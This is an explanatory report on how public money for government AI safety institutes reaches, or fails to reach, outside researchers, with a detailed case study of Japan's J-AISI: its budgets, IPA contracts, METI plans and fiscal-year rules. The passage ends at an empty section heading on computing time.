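# Why well-funded government AI safety institutes can fail to fund outside researchers

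## How public money gets from a budget to a researcher

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, group these three together because each is a technical government body that focuses on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general and has no power to regulate. Their main job is evaluation, in which staff give an AI model a set of tasks to learn what it can do, such as whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Their research, work on technical standards, and cooperation with companies and other governments build on these evaluations.

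Ten such bodies launched a joint network in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". The British government renamed its own institute (UK AISI) the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the network dropped "safety" from its name that December, as the UK government reported in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members, including Kenya and the European Union.

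*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), presented to Parliament by Britain's science ministry, DSIT, gives the institute three core functions: evaluating AI systems, driving foundational research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. Funding outside researchers is not a core function. They appear under research, mainly as people for the institute to convene, though the paper also says the institute would "conduct and support" fundamental work that others neglect, which permits funding them. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has a similar job. The OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026) describes its work as evaluation methods, benchmarks, guidelines and working groups. An institute could do all of this well without funding any outside researchers.

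Here, an outside researcher is a person or group that is neither on the institute's staff nor one of its formal partners. This includes someone working alone, a non-profit with five employees, or a university team, but not a company with a standing agreement to work with the institute.

### From the vote to the bank account

Suppose a legislature votes 100 million for an institute, and a researcher with a good idea wants 100,000 of it. The money has to go through a budget vote, a ministry, a host agency, a choice of legal form, a call for proposals, a selection, an agreement and a payment, and it can stop at any of these steps.

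Legislators usually vote money to a ministry for a stated purpose. If that purpose is buying computers, neither the ministry nor the bodies it funds can spend the money on research grants. The stated purpose is often broader. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI to pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards. That wording allows outside grants but doesn't set aside any money for them.

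The ministry then passes the money on, with instructions. Japan has a formal procedure for this because agencies at arm's length from the ministries do much of its public work. J-AISI's secretariat, for example, sits inside one of them, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). The minister sets an agency's goals for three to five years, the agency draws up a plan and a budget to meet them, and the minister approves the plan. The government then pays the agency an annual operating grant to run itself and carry out its assigned tasks. Japan's Board of Audit (2011) reviewed these grants in *独立行政法人における運営費交付金の状況について* and counted 83 agencies that received them, including IPA, at a total of about ¥1.6 trillion for fiscal 2010. The closest British equivalent is "grant-in-aid". If the goals and the plan leave out support for outside researchers, the agency has no reason to offer any and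 may not be allowed to.

Once the operating grant arrives, the agency can move money to unplanned uses without asking first, as long as it stays within its goals, and it can carry unspent money from year to year until the plan period ends. So if outside researchers get no money at this point, the reason may be managers' choices rather than a rule. Managers who need engineers, office space and computing time can spend the whole grant on those.

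The next step is choosing a legal form, which determines much of who can receive the money. Under a procurement contract, a public body buys a specified product or service for its own use. The U.S. Code (2021) requires federal agencies to use a procurement contract when the main purpose is to acquire something for the government's "direct benefit or use". For example, IPA's *入札説明書* (2026) gives the instructions for a tender that the agency opened on 6 February to hire a contractor to help run working groups on AI demonstration projects in business. IPA wrote the specification, asked each bidder for one total price, and scored the bids on price and quality together.

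Commissioned research (*itaku* in Japanese) is research that a public body buys under contract, setting the topic and the deliverables. For example, NEDO, Japan's energy and industrial technology agency, commissions research and development projects from outside bodies. A grant supports work that the recipient proposes, and the funder doesn't buy a product in return. The U.S. Code's *Using grant agreements* describes a grant as transferring something of value for "a public purpose of support or stimulation". UK AISI's first call to outsiders, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), offered grants. The institute invited researchers in any field to propose their own projects and expected to make about 20 small awards.

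The choice between a contract and a grant can determine whether someone working alone is eligible for funding at all. MEXT's *委託費と補助金の違い* (2011), a one-page comparison by Japan's education and science ministry, treats commissioned research (*itaku*) as the state's own work, which someone else carries out for a fee. The ministry signs these contracts only with institutions, but its grants can go to individuals. An official who chooses *itaku* under that rule therefore excludes every unaffiliated researcher, probably without considering them. The official may also have no choice, if the agency has legal authority to buy research but not to give grants.

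Then the agency has to tell people that the money exists. Under the UK government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 015* (2021), officials advertise grants and hold a competition by default. They may skip the competition if, for instance, only one organisation provides the service, the sum is too small to justify the effort, or there is an emergency that nobody could foresee. The UK government's *Competition for Funding* states that these rules do not apply to grant-in-aid, so an agency can receive its own money without competing for it and then make outsiders compete for a part of it.

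For purchases, the call is a tender. IPA (2026) lists among its expected orders for the year the management of its computer network, an analysis of digital strategy in Europe and help with a trade-fair stand. Some orders go to the lowest bid, some to the best mix of price and quality, and some to the winner of a proposal contest. For an extension of its email system, IPA planned a notice to check whether any other supplier could do the job before it settled on the one it had in mind. A researcher with an unsolicited idea has nothing to bid on in a list like this, and gets no money if no call fits the idea.

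Assessors compare the applications with criteria published in advance, and officials check the likely winners for financial weakness and risk of fraud. Applicants must also meet eligibility rules. UK AISI required them to be based in the UK and attached to a host organisation that could receive the funds, so a researcher without a host would be ineligible however good the proposal was.

A winner still has to sign an agreement. Under the British standard, its terms should cover eligible costs, milestones, insurance, audit, and the government's right to suspend payment or take money back. A small group can win and then find that it cannot meet one of these terms, such as insurance.

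Payment is the last step, and it often comes long after the work has begun. British departments normally pay grants in arrears, after the recipient has shown what it spent, and pay in advance only in exceptional cases. Contracts can make the recipient wait longer. In a tender of March 2026, IPA promised to pay once the work was complete, by the end of the month after the one in which it received a valid invoice. Someone who worked from April to September on those terms and invoiced in October might not be paid until the end of November, eight months after starting. A large firm can wait that long, but a researcher with rent to pay may have to turn the contract down.

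Researchers can also receive in-kind support, which means computing time, model access or staff instead of money. The Treasury's October 2026 package included a new biosecurity laboratory, separate from UK AISI, which is to get up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers can use credits like these to run experiments but not to pay salaries. Public money can also pass through an intermediary, an organisation that receives a large sum and makes smaller awards from it. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder of research, does this routinely, and it worked with UK AISI on the 2024 grants. An intermediary can spare an institute from building its own grants office, but it may also delay the money by adding another set of checks.

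### Measuring how much gets through

The simplest measure is the pass-through share:

*pass-through share = money paid to outside researchers in a period ÷ the institute's whole budget for the same period*

A hypothetical institute has a budget of 100 million a year, or 500 million over five years. If its five-year grant programme pays outside researchers a total of 40 million, they receive 8% of its budget over that period.

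A journalist who divides the five-year total of 40 million by the budget for a single year would get 40%, which makes the institute look like a generous funder. A critic could make the opposite mistake, dividing one year's payments of 8 million by the five-year budget, and get 1.6%. The share is 8% when the payments and the budget cover the same period.

This mistake is easy to make with real figures because governments announce funding over different periods. In their overview of funding, Araujo and colleagues list £100 million for Britain and $10 million for the United States. The British sum had to last until 2030, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* also notes, while the American sum was for 2024/2025. They list Canada's C$50 million without a period (Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* gives five years), and their figures for the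 European Union and Singapore are set-up funding. All these figures need to be put on a common basis before they are used to calculate ratios.

Counting announcements as payments is similarly misleading. The British standard distinguishes between the total available in a scheme, the amount of each award, and what the government actually pays against evidence of spending. Say the invented institute announces 20 million of awards in its first year. Some winners sign late, all of them claim in arrears, and the institute has paid out 3 million by the end of the year. The share for that year is 3%, not the 20% calculated from the announcement. A low first-year figure is therefore weak evidence of trouble, since later years will make up for it if claims come in as planned. Recipients may also have to return unspent money, which reduces the final total.

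Money that reaches an intermediary should count as funding for outside researchers only when the intermediary pays it out to them. Computing credits should be counted separately, since their list price may be far above what a researcher would have paid for them. An institute whose main task is testing AI models will need most of its budget for its own staff and machines, so a high share for outside researchers is not a goal in itself.

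### Three things called failure

A share near zero can come about in at least three ways, and people use the word "failure" for all of them.

The institute's money may never have been meant for outside researchers. If legislators approved it for testing and the institute spent it on testing, the money was used as intended. Critics can fairly argue that legislators should have chosen a different purpose, but that is an objection to the mandate, which a better application form would not fix. The wording of the budget and of the agency's plan can help show what the money was for.

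An agency may also fail to spend money that the government meant for outside work. The Board of Audit found that NEDO had been carrying unspent operating grants from year to year, partly because commissioned research had run late, and keeping the money in deposits. NEDO had expected about ¥39 million in interest for fiscal 2008 but received about ¥471 million, because both interest rates and the balance were higher than planned. Among the agencies whose plan periods ended between fiscal 2007 and 2009, the auditors counted 35 that finished with unspent operating grants, totaling ¥111.5 billion. In principle, money left at the end of a plan period goes back to the treasury. Comparing an agency's plan with its year-end accounts can show whether it underspent.

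The third possibility is that the money went out on time, but only to established partners. This is the hardest to see from a budget, because the line for "external research" will look adequate. Only a list of recipients would show that the same few companies and large institutes received everything and small non-profits got nothing. There may be decent reasons for this, such as security clearance or a skill nobody else has, and the British rules on uncontested awards allow for some of them.

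These problems can occur together. Part of a sum like the ¥8.8 billion associated with J-AISI could be tied to equipment, part could sit unspent, and part could go to familiar contractors. The reason money did not reach outside researchers could therefore differ for each part, so it makes sense to identify which part is in question first.

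## Japan's institute and the researchers it does not fund

In 2026 Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, posted an appeal for money on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the post, he says people often ask why J-AISI has about $56 million while Japan's other AI safety organisations have almost nothing. He answers that J-AISI runs no grant programme and that "nobody outside their industry partners can leverage the budget".

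Koskinen's group would benefit if this changed, and he says near the top of the post that his figures are "estimates by an interested party". He spent about 120 hours looking into the finances and grant applications of Japan's AI safety groups and independent researchers, and he published the spreadsheet so that others could correct it. He estimates that about ten groups have a combined shortfall of $2.1 million, and he thinks they could take on about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027. He estimates that a mid-career researcher in Japan costs an employer about $60,000 a year, with $40,000 going to salary and $20,000 to taxes, insurance and accounting. At that price, $2.1 million would pay for 35 of those 45 people for a year, so the groups would need to hire some people for less or add money of their own.

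People close to Koskinen sent off 20 to 25 grant applications during the year, and the only ones that succeeded were for tiny awards to cover event venues. These results suggest that the groups had no easy alternative to public money. J-AISI did not reject the applications, which went to funders in general, because it had no programme to apply to. The results also do not show that the proposals were good, since a funder with plenty of money might have turned some of them down too. Koskinen also knows about a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent safety research for six months or so, found no funding and left the field.

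He looked into J-AISI as a source of funding. After talking to its staff and others who know it well, he concluded that it could not feasibly fund the non-profit groups, partly because of overhead and partly because its staff had no time. For now, J-AISI and the groups mostly run events together.

J-AISI's description of its work fits his claim that it has no grant programme. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), a slide deck dated 1 July, lists three roles: helping the government with studies and standards, acting as Japan's hub for AI safety, and leading cooperation with other countries. As a hub, J-AISI collects information and connects companies, associations and public laboratories, but none of the three roles includes funding outside research.

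### What the $56 million is for

Koskinen's $56 million comes from a supplementary budget rather than an annual one. A supplementary budget is extra spending that the legislature approves during a financial year, usually for stated purposes and with a short time to spend it. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan of 7 April for strengthening J-AISI, lists ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and a total of ¥8.8 billion from the fiscal 2025 one, a 23-fold increase. The ¥8.8 billion equals Koskinen's figure at about ¥157 to the dollar.

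Regular funding is on a different scale. A Cabinet Office list of AI requests for the ordinary fiscal 2026 budget includes ¥680 million for J-AISI and related bodies to work together on securing the use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This was only a request, and J-AISI would not necessarily have received all of the money.

Koskinen's funding gap comes to about ¥330 million at the same exchange rate. That is under 4% of the ¥8.8 billion, but about half of the ¥680 million request and 87% of the ¥380 million from the year before. J-AISI could easily have closed the gap once out of its windfall, but closing it every year would take a large part of the budget it can expect in normal times.

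An even larger figure in circulation, ¥24 billion, overstates J-AISI's funding. It is the total for one heading in the Cabinet Office's December 2025 list of AI measures. Strengthening J-AISI comes first under that heading, which also covers safety rules for robots, research on the transparency of generative AI, technology against false information online and help for governments in Southeast Asia.

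The April plan lists four uses for the ¥8.8 billion, without a sum for each:

- methods for evaluating AI, mainly for checking that its output in Japanese is safe, which J-AISI will offer to companies;
- guidelines for evaluating the safety of AI agents, and tools for checking AI systems;
- research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, which J-AISI will commission from AIST, a large national laboratory, together with guidelines and preparation for international standards;
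- studies on how to test the most advanced models, agents and robots in advance, as a step towards a dedicated test facility.

Any of these could involve outside researchers, but only in work that J-AISI has already defined. The only recipient on the list, AIST, is one of J-AISI's formal partners, so the commission would not count towards the pass-through share.

METI, the economy and industry ministry, had already described part of this spending in more detail in a January plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). The plan's targets are one guide to AI agents, one tool for testing the risks specific to agents, three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The schedule runs to March 2027, and private companies will do much of the work on commission. METI says the aim is to make companies confident enough to invest more in AI. Research into why some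 models deceive their users would not count toward these targets unless it produced one of the datasets or tools.

Judging by the stated uses, the government never meant this money for projects that outsiders propose, so the lack of grants does not look like an administrative accident.

The Cabinet Office also criticized J-AISI, judging on the last slide of the April plan that it did not have the people or equipment to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. It wrote that Japan's national laboratories know a good deal about AI safety, but that J-AISI had not managed to direct them and only used what they produced. J-AISI did no analysis of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, or of models built to malfunction or sway people's opinions. It had produced only guides for companies. The Cabinet Office attributed this to a shortage of staff and money.

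This verdict differs from Koskinen's description of the budget as massive, probably because the two describe different periods. The verdict covers J-AISI's first two years, when it had little funding and the ¥8.8 billion had barely begun to arrive.

The Cabinet Office did not list the lack of funding for independent researchers or non-profits among J-AISI's weaknesses. Its officials knew that an institute can provide such funding, because the same document describes a fund of about ¥3 billion that the British and Canadian institutes had announced for research on controlling AI. The closest thing it proposed for Japan was to make J-AISI easier for researchers to cooperate with and to build a community with the partner laboratories.

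### Who has done paid work for J-AISI

IPA signs J-AISI's contracts, so the payments appear in IPA's monthly notices, alongside orders for office furniture and exam certificates. The notices do not label them as J-AISI's, but readers can identify them by their subject and by the responsible officer, Kenji Hiramoto, who heads an IPA department and is also a deputy director of J-AISI. IPA's *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構の契約に係る情報の公表（令和7年6月分）*, the notice for June 2025, lists one such contract, and the notice for May 2026 lists another. The second came from the March 2026 tender with payment on completion.

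Other names come from the April plan and Japan AISI's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). An engineer at a Tokyo start-up has also written publicly about the firm's contract with Japan AISI and the Cabinet Office.

| Who | Work | Payment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC Consulting | Helping to update the national AI guidelines for business | ¥41.8 million, June 2025 | IPA |
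| Mitsubishi Research Institute | Developing and promoting J-AISI's evaluation environment, a set of tools and data for testing AI | ¥36.3 million, May 2026 | IPA |
| NEC | A tool that checks automatically whether an AI system gives out harmful information | Contract, sum unknown | Cabinet Office |
| Tokyo start-up | An environment for evaluating the most advanced models | Contract, sum unknown | An engineer at the firm |
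| AIST | Safety of robots that work alongside people | Planned commission, sum unknown | Cabinet Office |
| US research firm | Study of AI governance and cybersecurity in the United States | Probably paid, sum unknown | J-AISI |
| Kyoto University | Joint research on laws and standards for AI | Unknown | J-AISI |

The Kyoto team is the only one listed from a university, and it may not have been paid. In joint research each side can cover its own costs, and the annual report describes the topic but not the money. AIST ran an AI safety project from April 2025 to March 2026, but AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"* shows that the money came through NEDO, not J-AISI.

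Many more organisations work with J-AISI, with no sign that it pays them. About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to comment on the evaluation environment. More than 30 organisations take part in a working group that tries out safety evaluation in fields such as healthcare and robotics, and 11 industry associations have joined its discussions on AI security. The National Institute of Informatics, a partner laboratory, made a dataset for safer output in Japanese, which J-AISI then shared with other countries under its own name. J-AISI also has a memorandum of cooperation with the AI company Anthropic. An outside group could gain contacts and influence by joining some of this work, but it would not get money for salaries.

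Koskinen's phrase "nobody outside their industry partners" is wrong if taken literally. J-AISI's formal partners are five public bodies, including AIST and IPA itself. PwC and Mitsubishi Research Institute won their contracts through open tenders. A national laboratory is due to receive some of the new money, and a start-up already has a contract.

The evidence is much stronger for a narrower claim: none of the known recipients is an independent researcher or a small non-profit, and J-AISI is not known to have paid anyone for a project they had devised themselves. In December 2024 IPA advertised a tender for preliminary research on the evaluation environment. The following March it was answering questions about a tender with the same title, so it apparently had to advertise twice. In IPA's *一般競争入札（総合評価落札方式）に関する質問及び回答（Q&A）* (2025), one would-be bidder asked whether the prototype could ignore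 the security of the data used to train a model. IPA said no, because some organisations train their own models and know what data went in. That was a sensible answer from a customer, but it shows that IPA decided what the research would cover.

### IPA already pays individuals for their own ideas

The June 2025 notice also lists 43 contracts that IPA signed that month with private individuals, which neither Koskinen nor the Cabinet Office mentions. IPA withheld the individuals' names as personal information. Its innovation department had invited proposals and picked the ones it thought best. The projects were to include an app for practising the guitar, a more fault-tolerant version of a common database program, and software that measures the vital signs of cats and dogs without touching them. Each contract was worth between ¥1.4 million and ¥4 million, and they totalled about ¥139 million.

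None of this money was J-AISI's, and the awards were legally contracts, not grants. Even so, the agency that houses J-AISI's secretariat knows how to run an open call, judge proposals from people without an institutional affiliation, and pay them. The average award is about ¥3.2 million ($21,000), enough for a project of a few months and roughly a third of what Koskinen thinks a researcher costs for a year.

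IPA pays universities and non-profits too. In the same month it gave Toyo University a ¥251 million contract, without a competition, for work on a cybersecurity training programme. In June 2026 IPA awarded ¥16 million to the Japan Network Security Association, a non-profit corporation, for a study of cybersecurity services.

The innovation department's scheme makes it hard to argue that J-AISI's host cannot pay such people. J-AISI may still be unable to copy the scheme right away, because the department may have instructions from its ministry, or a budget line, that J-AISI lacks.

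### Is money the problem?

The engineer at the Tokyo start-up grants that Koskinen is partly right about funding, but thinks Japan's trouble is that it has not decided what kind of AI safety research it wants to be good at. Until it does, the engineer believes, more money will change nothing.

Like Koskinen, the engineer is not neutral. J-AISI pays the firm, and the engineer has spent about two months working with people at J-AISI and the Cabinet Office. But the engineer also teaches a course in technical AI safety and does research with one of Tokyo's independent groups, so the argument does not come from someone hostile to those groups.

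The engineer argues that companies across Asia are adopting advanced AI faster than governments can supervise it, and that a government can respond by picking a research problem that fits its own needs and becoming known for it. Singapore chose the testing of AI systems that companies already use, including the question of which testers a company can trust. Every six months, South Korea's institute evaluates the models that Korean teams build in a national competition. In the engineer's view, a clear speciality attracts researchers and foreign organisations and gives a government a reason to spend, but Japan does not have one.

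There is little evidence for the later steps. The engineer points out that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, opened its first foreign office in Singapore in July 2026, the same month Singapore published a list of research priorities, but admits that one may not have caused the other.

Japan also has a plan. In April, the Cabinet Office gave J-AISI four tasks and a roadmap to fiscal 2028. The tasks are to create ways to measure AI, learn to evaluate it, collect and share information, and lead international cooperation. But the document also partly supports the engineer. It sorts other countries' institutes into three types and proposes that Japan take the best of each, which comes close to not choosing. One of the main comments the Cabinet Office recorded from its March consultations was to set priorities, given J-AISI's resources and the time available.

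The dozen people Koskinen knows left because nobody would pay them. A salary would probably have kept some of them in research whatever the government had decided about specialities, so the claim that money would change nothing is too strong. Britain's institute opened its 2024 call to researchers in any field rather than waiting for a narrow speciality. But the engineer has a point about what J-AISI itself would do with a grants budget. Officials who have not settled which questions matter would struggle to choose between 40 proposals, and they might well pick those most like the guides they already publish.

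Koskinen's account explains why Japan's small groups depend on volunteers and why people leave. The engineer's account helps explain why J-AISI planned a little work in many areas when it finally had money. Neither explains why an agency that holds a contest to fund outside software developers, including one who wrote guitar software, has not held a similar contest for AI safety.

### The position in December 2026

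IPA's forecast of its orders for fiscal 2026, which it updated in June, has 118 entries. Eight of them are for J-AISI:

- updating the AI guidelines for business;
- following developments abroad and supporting international work;
- rebuilding J-AISI's website;
- revising its safety guides;
- computing services for benchmarks and the evaluation environment;
- a pilot of conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product meets a standard;
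- developing and maintaining evaluation tools;
- running the working groups.

All eight are competitive tenders, and none invites researchers to propose a project. For the website and the computing services, price alone determines the winner. In a tender for computing services, IPA (2026) also accepted only Japanese for the contract procedure, which would be a difficulty for some of the foreign researchers Koskinen has in mind.

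A non-profit that met the bidding requirements could compete for these orders, as the security association did for its contract. The study of developments abroad is probably the best fit for a small policy group, but the group would be doing J-AISI's research and would have to find other time for its own. The forecast is not binding and IPA can add orders to it, so a research call was possible later in the year, but none is known to have been issued.

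It is unclear how much of the ¥8.8 billion J-AISI has spent, because IPA's notices list contracts one at a time and do not record which budget pays for each. Mitsubishi Research Institute's ¥36.3 million contract would be 0.4% of the total, if it came out of that money at all. IPA published ten of its larger awards from June 2026, and none was for J-AISI. Low spending by the summer was in line with J-AISI's schedule, since five of its eight orders were not due to open until the July to September quarter and two were due later still. The accounts for the year to March 2027 will be a fairer test of whether J-AISI can spend its budget.

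J-AISI's funding for fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027, is also not yet clear. In December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for steady operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI. The Cabinet Office agreed in April 2026 to look into this and into becoming one of the ministries in charge of J-AISI, which would require a change in the law. Steady funding may matter more to outside researchers than the amount. J-AISI can spend a one-off sum on a tool that a contractor finishes by March, but it cannot safely use that sum to promise a researcher three years' salary.

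## What the budget is already committed to

By the time J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion reached IPA in early 2026, METI had written detailed plans for at least part of it, and the money came with a list of things for J-AISI to produce. An institute may also have less to give outside researchers than its headline budget suggests, because the money may lapse on a fixed date, the figure may cover five years instead of one, or it may include computing time, which can't be spent on wages.

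### What METI planned to buy

METI's January plan for strengthening J-AISI includes a chart of where the money goes. The Cabinet Office transfers it to METI, METI pays it to IPA as an operating grant, and IPA, acting for J-AISI, commissions work from private companies. The chart ends with those companies and shows no branch for universities, non-profits or individuals. *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a Cabinet Office paper from the same period, dates the first transfer to 30 January.

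METI wrote the plan on the standard form for BRIDGE, a government programme for turning research results into products and services. In the first half of the work, a contractor surveys how companies in Japan and abroad build and use AI agents, and J-AISI uses the findings to write one guide. A contractor then builds one tool for checking AI systems against the guide. The second half produces three datasets of questions and answers and one program that uses such data to evaluate AI systems. A contractor also studies how other certification schemes work so that J-AISI can design its own.

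METI listed all of these deliverables as commissioned work except the guide. All the work, including signing contracts, has to fit into the 15 months from January 2026 to March 2027. The guide depends on the survey and the tool depends on the guide, so a late start on the survey would delay both.

Some of the work is close to what independent safety researchers already study. METI wanted benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, in areas that include AI agents and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). A small independent group might well be able to contribute. On one page METI describes the contractors as "private companies and others", so it did not formally rule such a group out. But the group would have to win a commission and then build what the specification required.

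A related plan for robots, METI's *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026), is a little more open to outside researchers. One stream of money goes to IPA so that J-AISI can run working groups and update guidelines. Another goes from METI to AIST, the national laboratory, which passes some of it on to universities, companies and research bodies through commissions or joint research. The timetable also includes time for writing academic papers, which the J-AISI plan does not.

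The university teams would still work towards METI's targets. By March 2027 AIST and its partners must write three reports on evaluation technology and run trials on four AI products or services, two that help people in daily life and two that involve robots working alongside people. They must also produce a guideline on AI agents and a handbook for companies. A university group that already studies robot safety could fit in easily, but one that studies deception in language models probably could not.

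The chart also raises doubt about whether J-AISI controlled all of the ¥8.8 billion. In April the Cabinet Office counted robot research at AIST among the uses of that sum and wrote that J-AISI would commission it. In METI's chart from January, however, the money for AIST does not pass through IPA. If METI kept to that arrangement, part of "J-AISI's budget" never entered J-AISI's accounts, and its managers could not have redirected it.

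The government's own budget lines are broader still. The Cabinet Office's December 2025 list includes the strengthening of J-AISI in a ¥34.1 billion line, without a separate figure for it. The same line apparently also covers AI robots for shipyards and trials of generative AI at regional banks.

These purposes are not completely fixed. The Cabinet Office's early paper listed five uses for the ¥8.8 billion, but its April plan listed four, omitting an update of J-AISI's existing work, including its response to cyberattacks that use AI. The general rules for operating grants also let an agency such as IPA move money around within its goals. METI's targets may therefore constrain J-AISI more than the law does. A manager who put a tenth of the money into research grants might break no rule but still have to explain to METI why there were two datasets instead of three.

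### What happens at the end of March

Japan's fiscal year ends on 31 March, and a ministry must normally spend each year's money within that year. The Tohoku Local Finance Bureau's *繰越し・翌債承認申請の手引き* (2026) explains that any money left over lapses, and the ministry has to pay for unfinished work out of the next year's budget. Ministries have even less time to spend supplementary money. The Cabinet Office transferred J-AISI's money on 30 January, two months before the fiscal year ended.

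The law allows ministries to carry money over, but for the main type of carry-over, parliament has to agree in advance that the ministry might not finish spending the money in time. Osaka Prefecture's note on a school-building subsidy lists typical reasons, such as bad weather, trouble acquiring land and shortages of materials. These reasons suit a construction project better than a research project delayed because nobody suitable applied for the job.

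Ministries and local governments have complained that the conditions for carrying over funds were unclear, the procedure complicated and approval slow. The finance ministry acknowledged this in its carry-over guidebook and simplified the process in 2010. Carry-over is legally an exception, but according to Jiji Press' *予算繰り越し、30兆円 過去最大、コロナ補正執行遅れ* (2021), the government carried ¥30.8 trillion out of fiscal 2020, four times the previous record, largely because it was slow to spend three supplementary budgets for the pandemic.

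The effect on a particular programme depends a lot on who receives the money. MEXT (2025), the communications ministry, the Cabinet Secretariat and the Cabinet Office have each published how they used their money from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. The table gives five examples in billions of yen. Small gaps in the figures are due to rounding.

| Purpose | Ministry or office | Budget | Spent by March 2025 | Carried over |
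|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants (KAKENHI) | MEXT | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Data for large language models | Communications ministry | 11.9 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | Cabinet Secretariat | 27.8 | 3.0 | 24.8 |
| Upgrade of an X-ray research facility | MEXT | 17.0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Ocean policy | Cabinet Office | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |

The communications ministry counted its language-model money as spent because it had granted the money to NICT, a national laboratory, in March 2025, though NICT can hardly have used it all by the end of that month. J-AISI's money took a similar route, so the March 2026 deadline probably stopped mattering once METI had paid IPA. From then on the looser rules for operating grants applied, so March 2027 looks like METI's deadline for the work, not the date the money expires.

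After the cybersecurity money was carried over, the Cabinet Secretariat spent ¥21.3 billion of the ¥24.8 billion in the second year and left ¥3.4 billion unused, because contracts had cost less than it expected. The unused sum was about ten times the funding gap that Koskinen estimates for Japan's safety groups, but money saved on one purpose does not become available for another.

KAKENHI, Japan's main scheme of competitive grants for researchers' own projects, is evidence against blaming the fiscal calendar. MEXT paid out all ¥5.2 billion of the scheme's extra money within the fiscal year. Individual researchers may have received it later, but MEXT evidently could put one-off money into research grants at short notice. KAKENHI already had rules, assessors and a supply of applicants, all of which J-AISI would have had to create first.

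### Why a short deadline favours large contracts

An official in a hurry has good reason to sign a few large contracts instead of many small ones. To spend ¥1 billion, IPA would need about 28 contracts the size of Mitsubishi Research Institute's (¥36.3 million), or more than 300 the size of its average award to individuals (¥3.2 million). For each award, staff must select a recipient, run checks, sign an agreement and make the payment, and this takes more than a tenth as long for an award a tenth the size.

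Officials also save time by using suppliers they know. An established contractor has staff ready to start and has filled in the forms before, while a new non-profit may need help with both. For example, the Cabinet Office committed its ocean-policy money, several hundred million yen, through five contracts signed between late February and late May 2025. The first went to Mitsubishi Research Institute, and the others went to contractors that included marine and aerial survey firms. These choices are not suspicious, since few small groups own survey aircraft.

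J-AISI faced the same pressure in 2026, when most of its planned orders were due to open in July or later. METI's timetable left six months for bidding, work and delivery on an order that opened at the end of September. A consultancy could assign staff immediately, but a researcher who had to recruit an assistant might spend half that time hiring.

The best-known evidence on deadlines like these comes from US federal procurement, where agencies also lose money that they do not commit in time. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. The last week therefore accounted for almost 9% of the year's spending, compared with about 2% if spending were even.

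Liebman and Mahoney found that information technology projects from the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings, which suggests that agencies in the year-end rush were not simply paying for good projects late. They also analysed what agencies would gain from being able to roll unused money into the next year.

This finding applies quite well to J-AISI's tools and datasets, which are IT projects that a public body buys under contract. It applies much less to research grants, because Liebman and Mahoney studied purchases, and a rating for a software project is a poor guide to the value of a research idea. A surge in spending also does not show that the late money went to familiar suppliers. That claim rests on the practical reasons above.

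The comparison is weaker still because IPA can keep operating grants beyond March, and an agency that can save money has less reason to rush its spending. A year-end surplus might even help outside researchers if a funder had good proposals it had been unable to afford, but J-AISI has none because it has never asked for proposals.

### Totals that cover several years

The Cabinet Office used a table comparing three institutes' budgets to argue for a bigger J-AISI. The table lists ¥380 million for Japan from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, an "initial budget" of £100 million (about ¥20 billion) for Britain, and $10 million (about ¥1.5 billion) for the United States for fiscal 2024. By these figures, Britain's institute had more than 50 times as much money as Japan's.

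But the £100 million was the initial investment in the taskforce that became UK AISI. When the British government launched the institute in November 2023, it said it would keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade. The £100 million is therefore neither UK AISI's annual budget nor its total funding to 2030, and the ratio of 50 to one compares Britain's start-up money with a single round of extra money for Japan. Canada's C$50 million covers five years.

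Critics of J-AISI can also mistake the ¥8.8 billion for an annual budget. Together with the earlier ¥380 million, it brings J-AISI's supplementary budget funding to an average of a little under ¥3 billion a year from its founding in February 2024 to March 2027. That figure excludes regular funding, and it would be a poor basis for planning because the amounts varied greatly from year to year.

An institute may not yet have all the money in a multi-year total. Japan's constitution requires the cabinet to submit a budget to parliament every year, and the Hokkaido Local Finance Bureau's *繰越し・翌債承認事務* (2024) explains that in principle one year's budget must not bind the next. The law allows exceptions for some long projects. Otherwise, a minister who announces five years of funding can only promise to request the last four years' money in later budgets.

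Research salaries run for years, so a grant that covers them can commit money that legislators have not yet approved. Suppose an institute announces 50 million over five years and receives 10 million in the first. If its staff and computers cost 9 million that year, it has 1 million left for outside researchers. A three-year award of 1 million a year would use all of that and commit another 2 million from later budgets. A cautious manager might offer one-year awards instead, or none.

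### Computing time does not pay salaries

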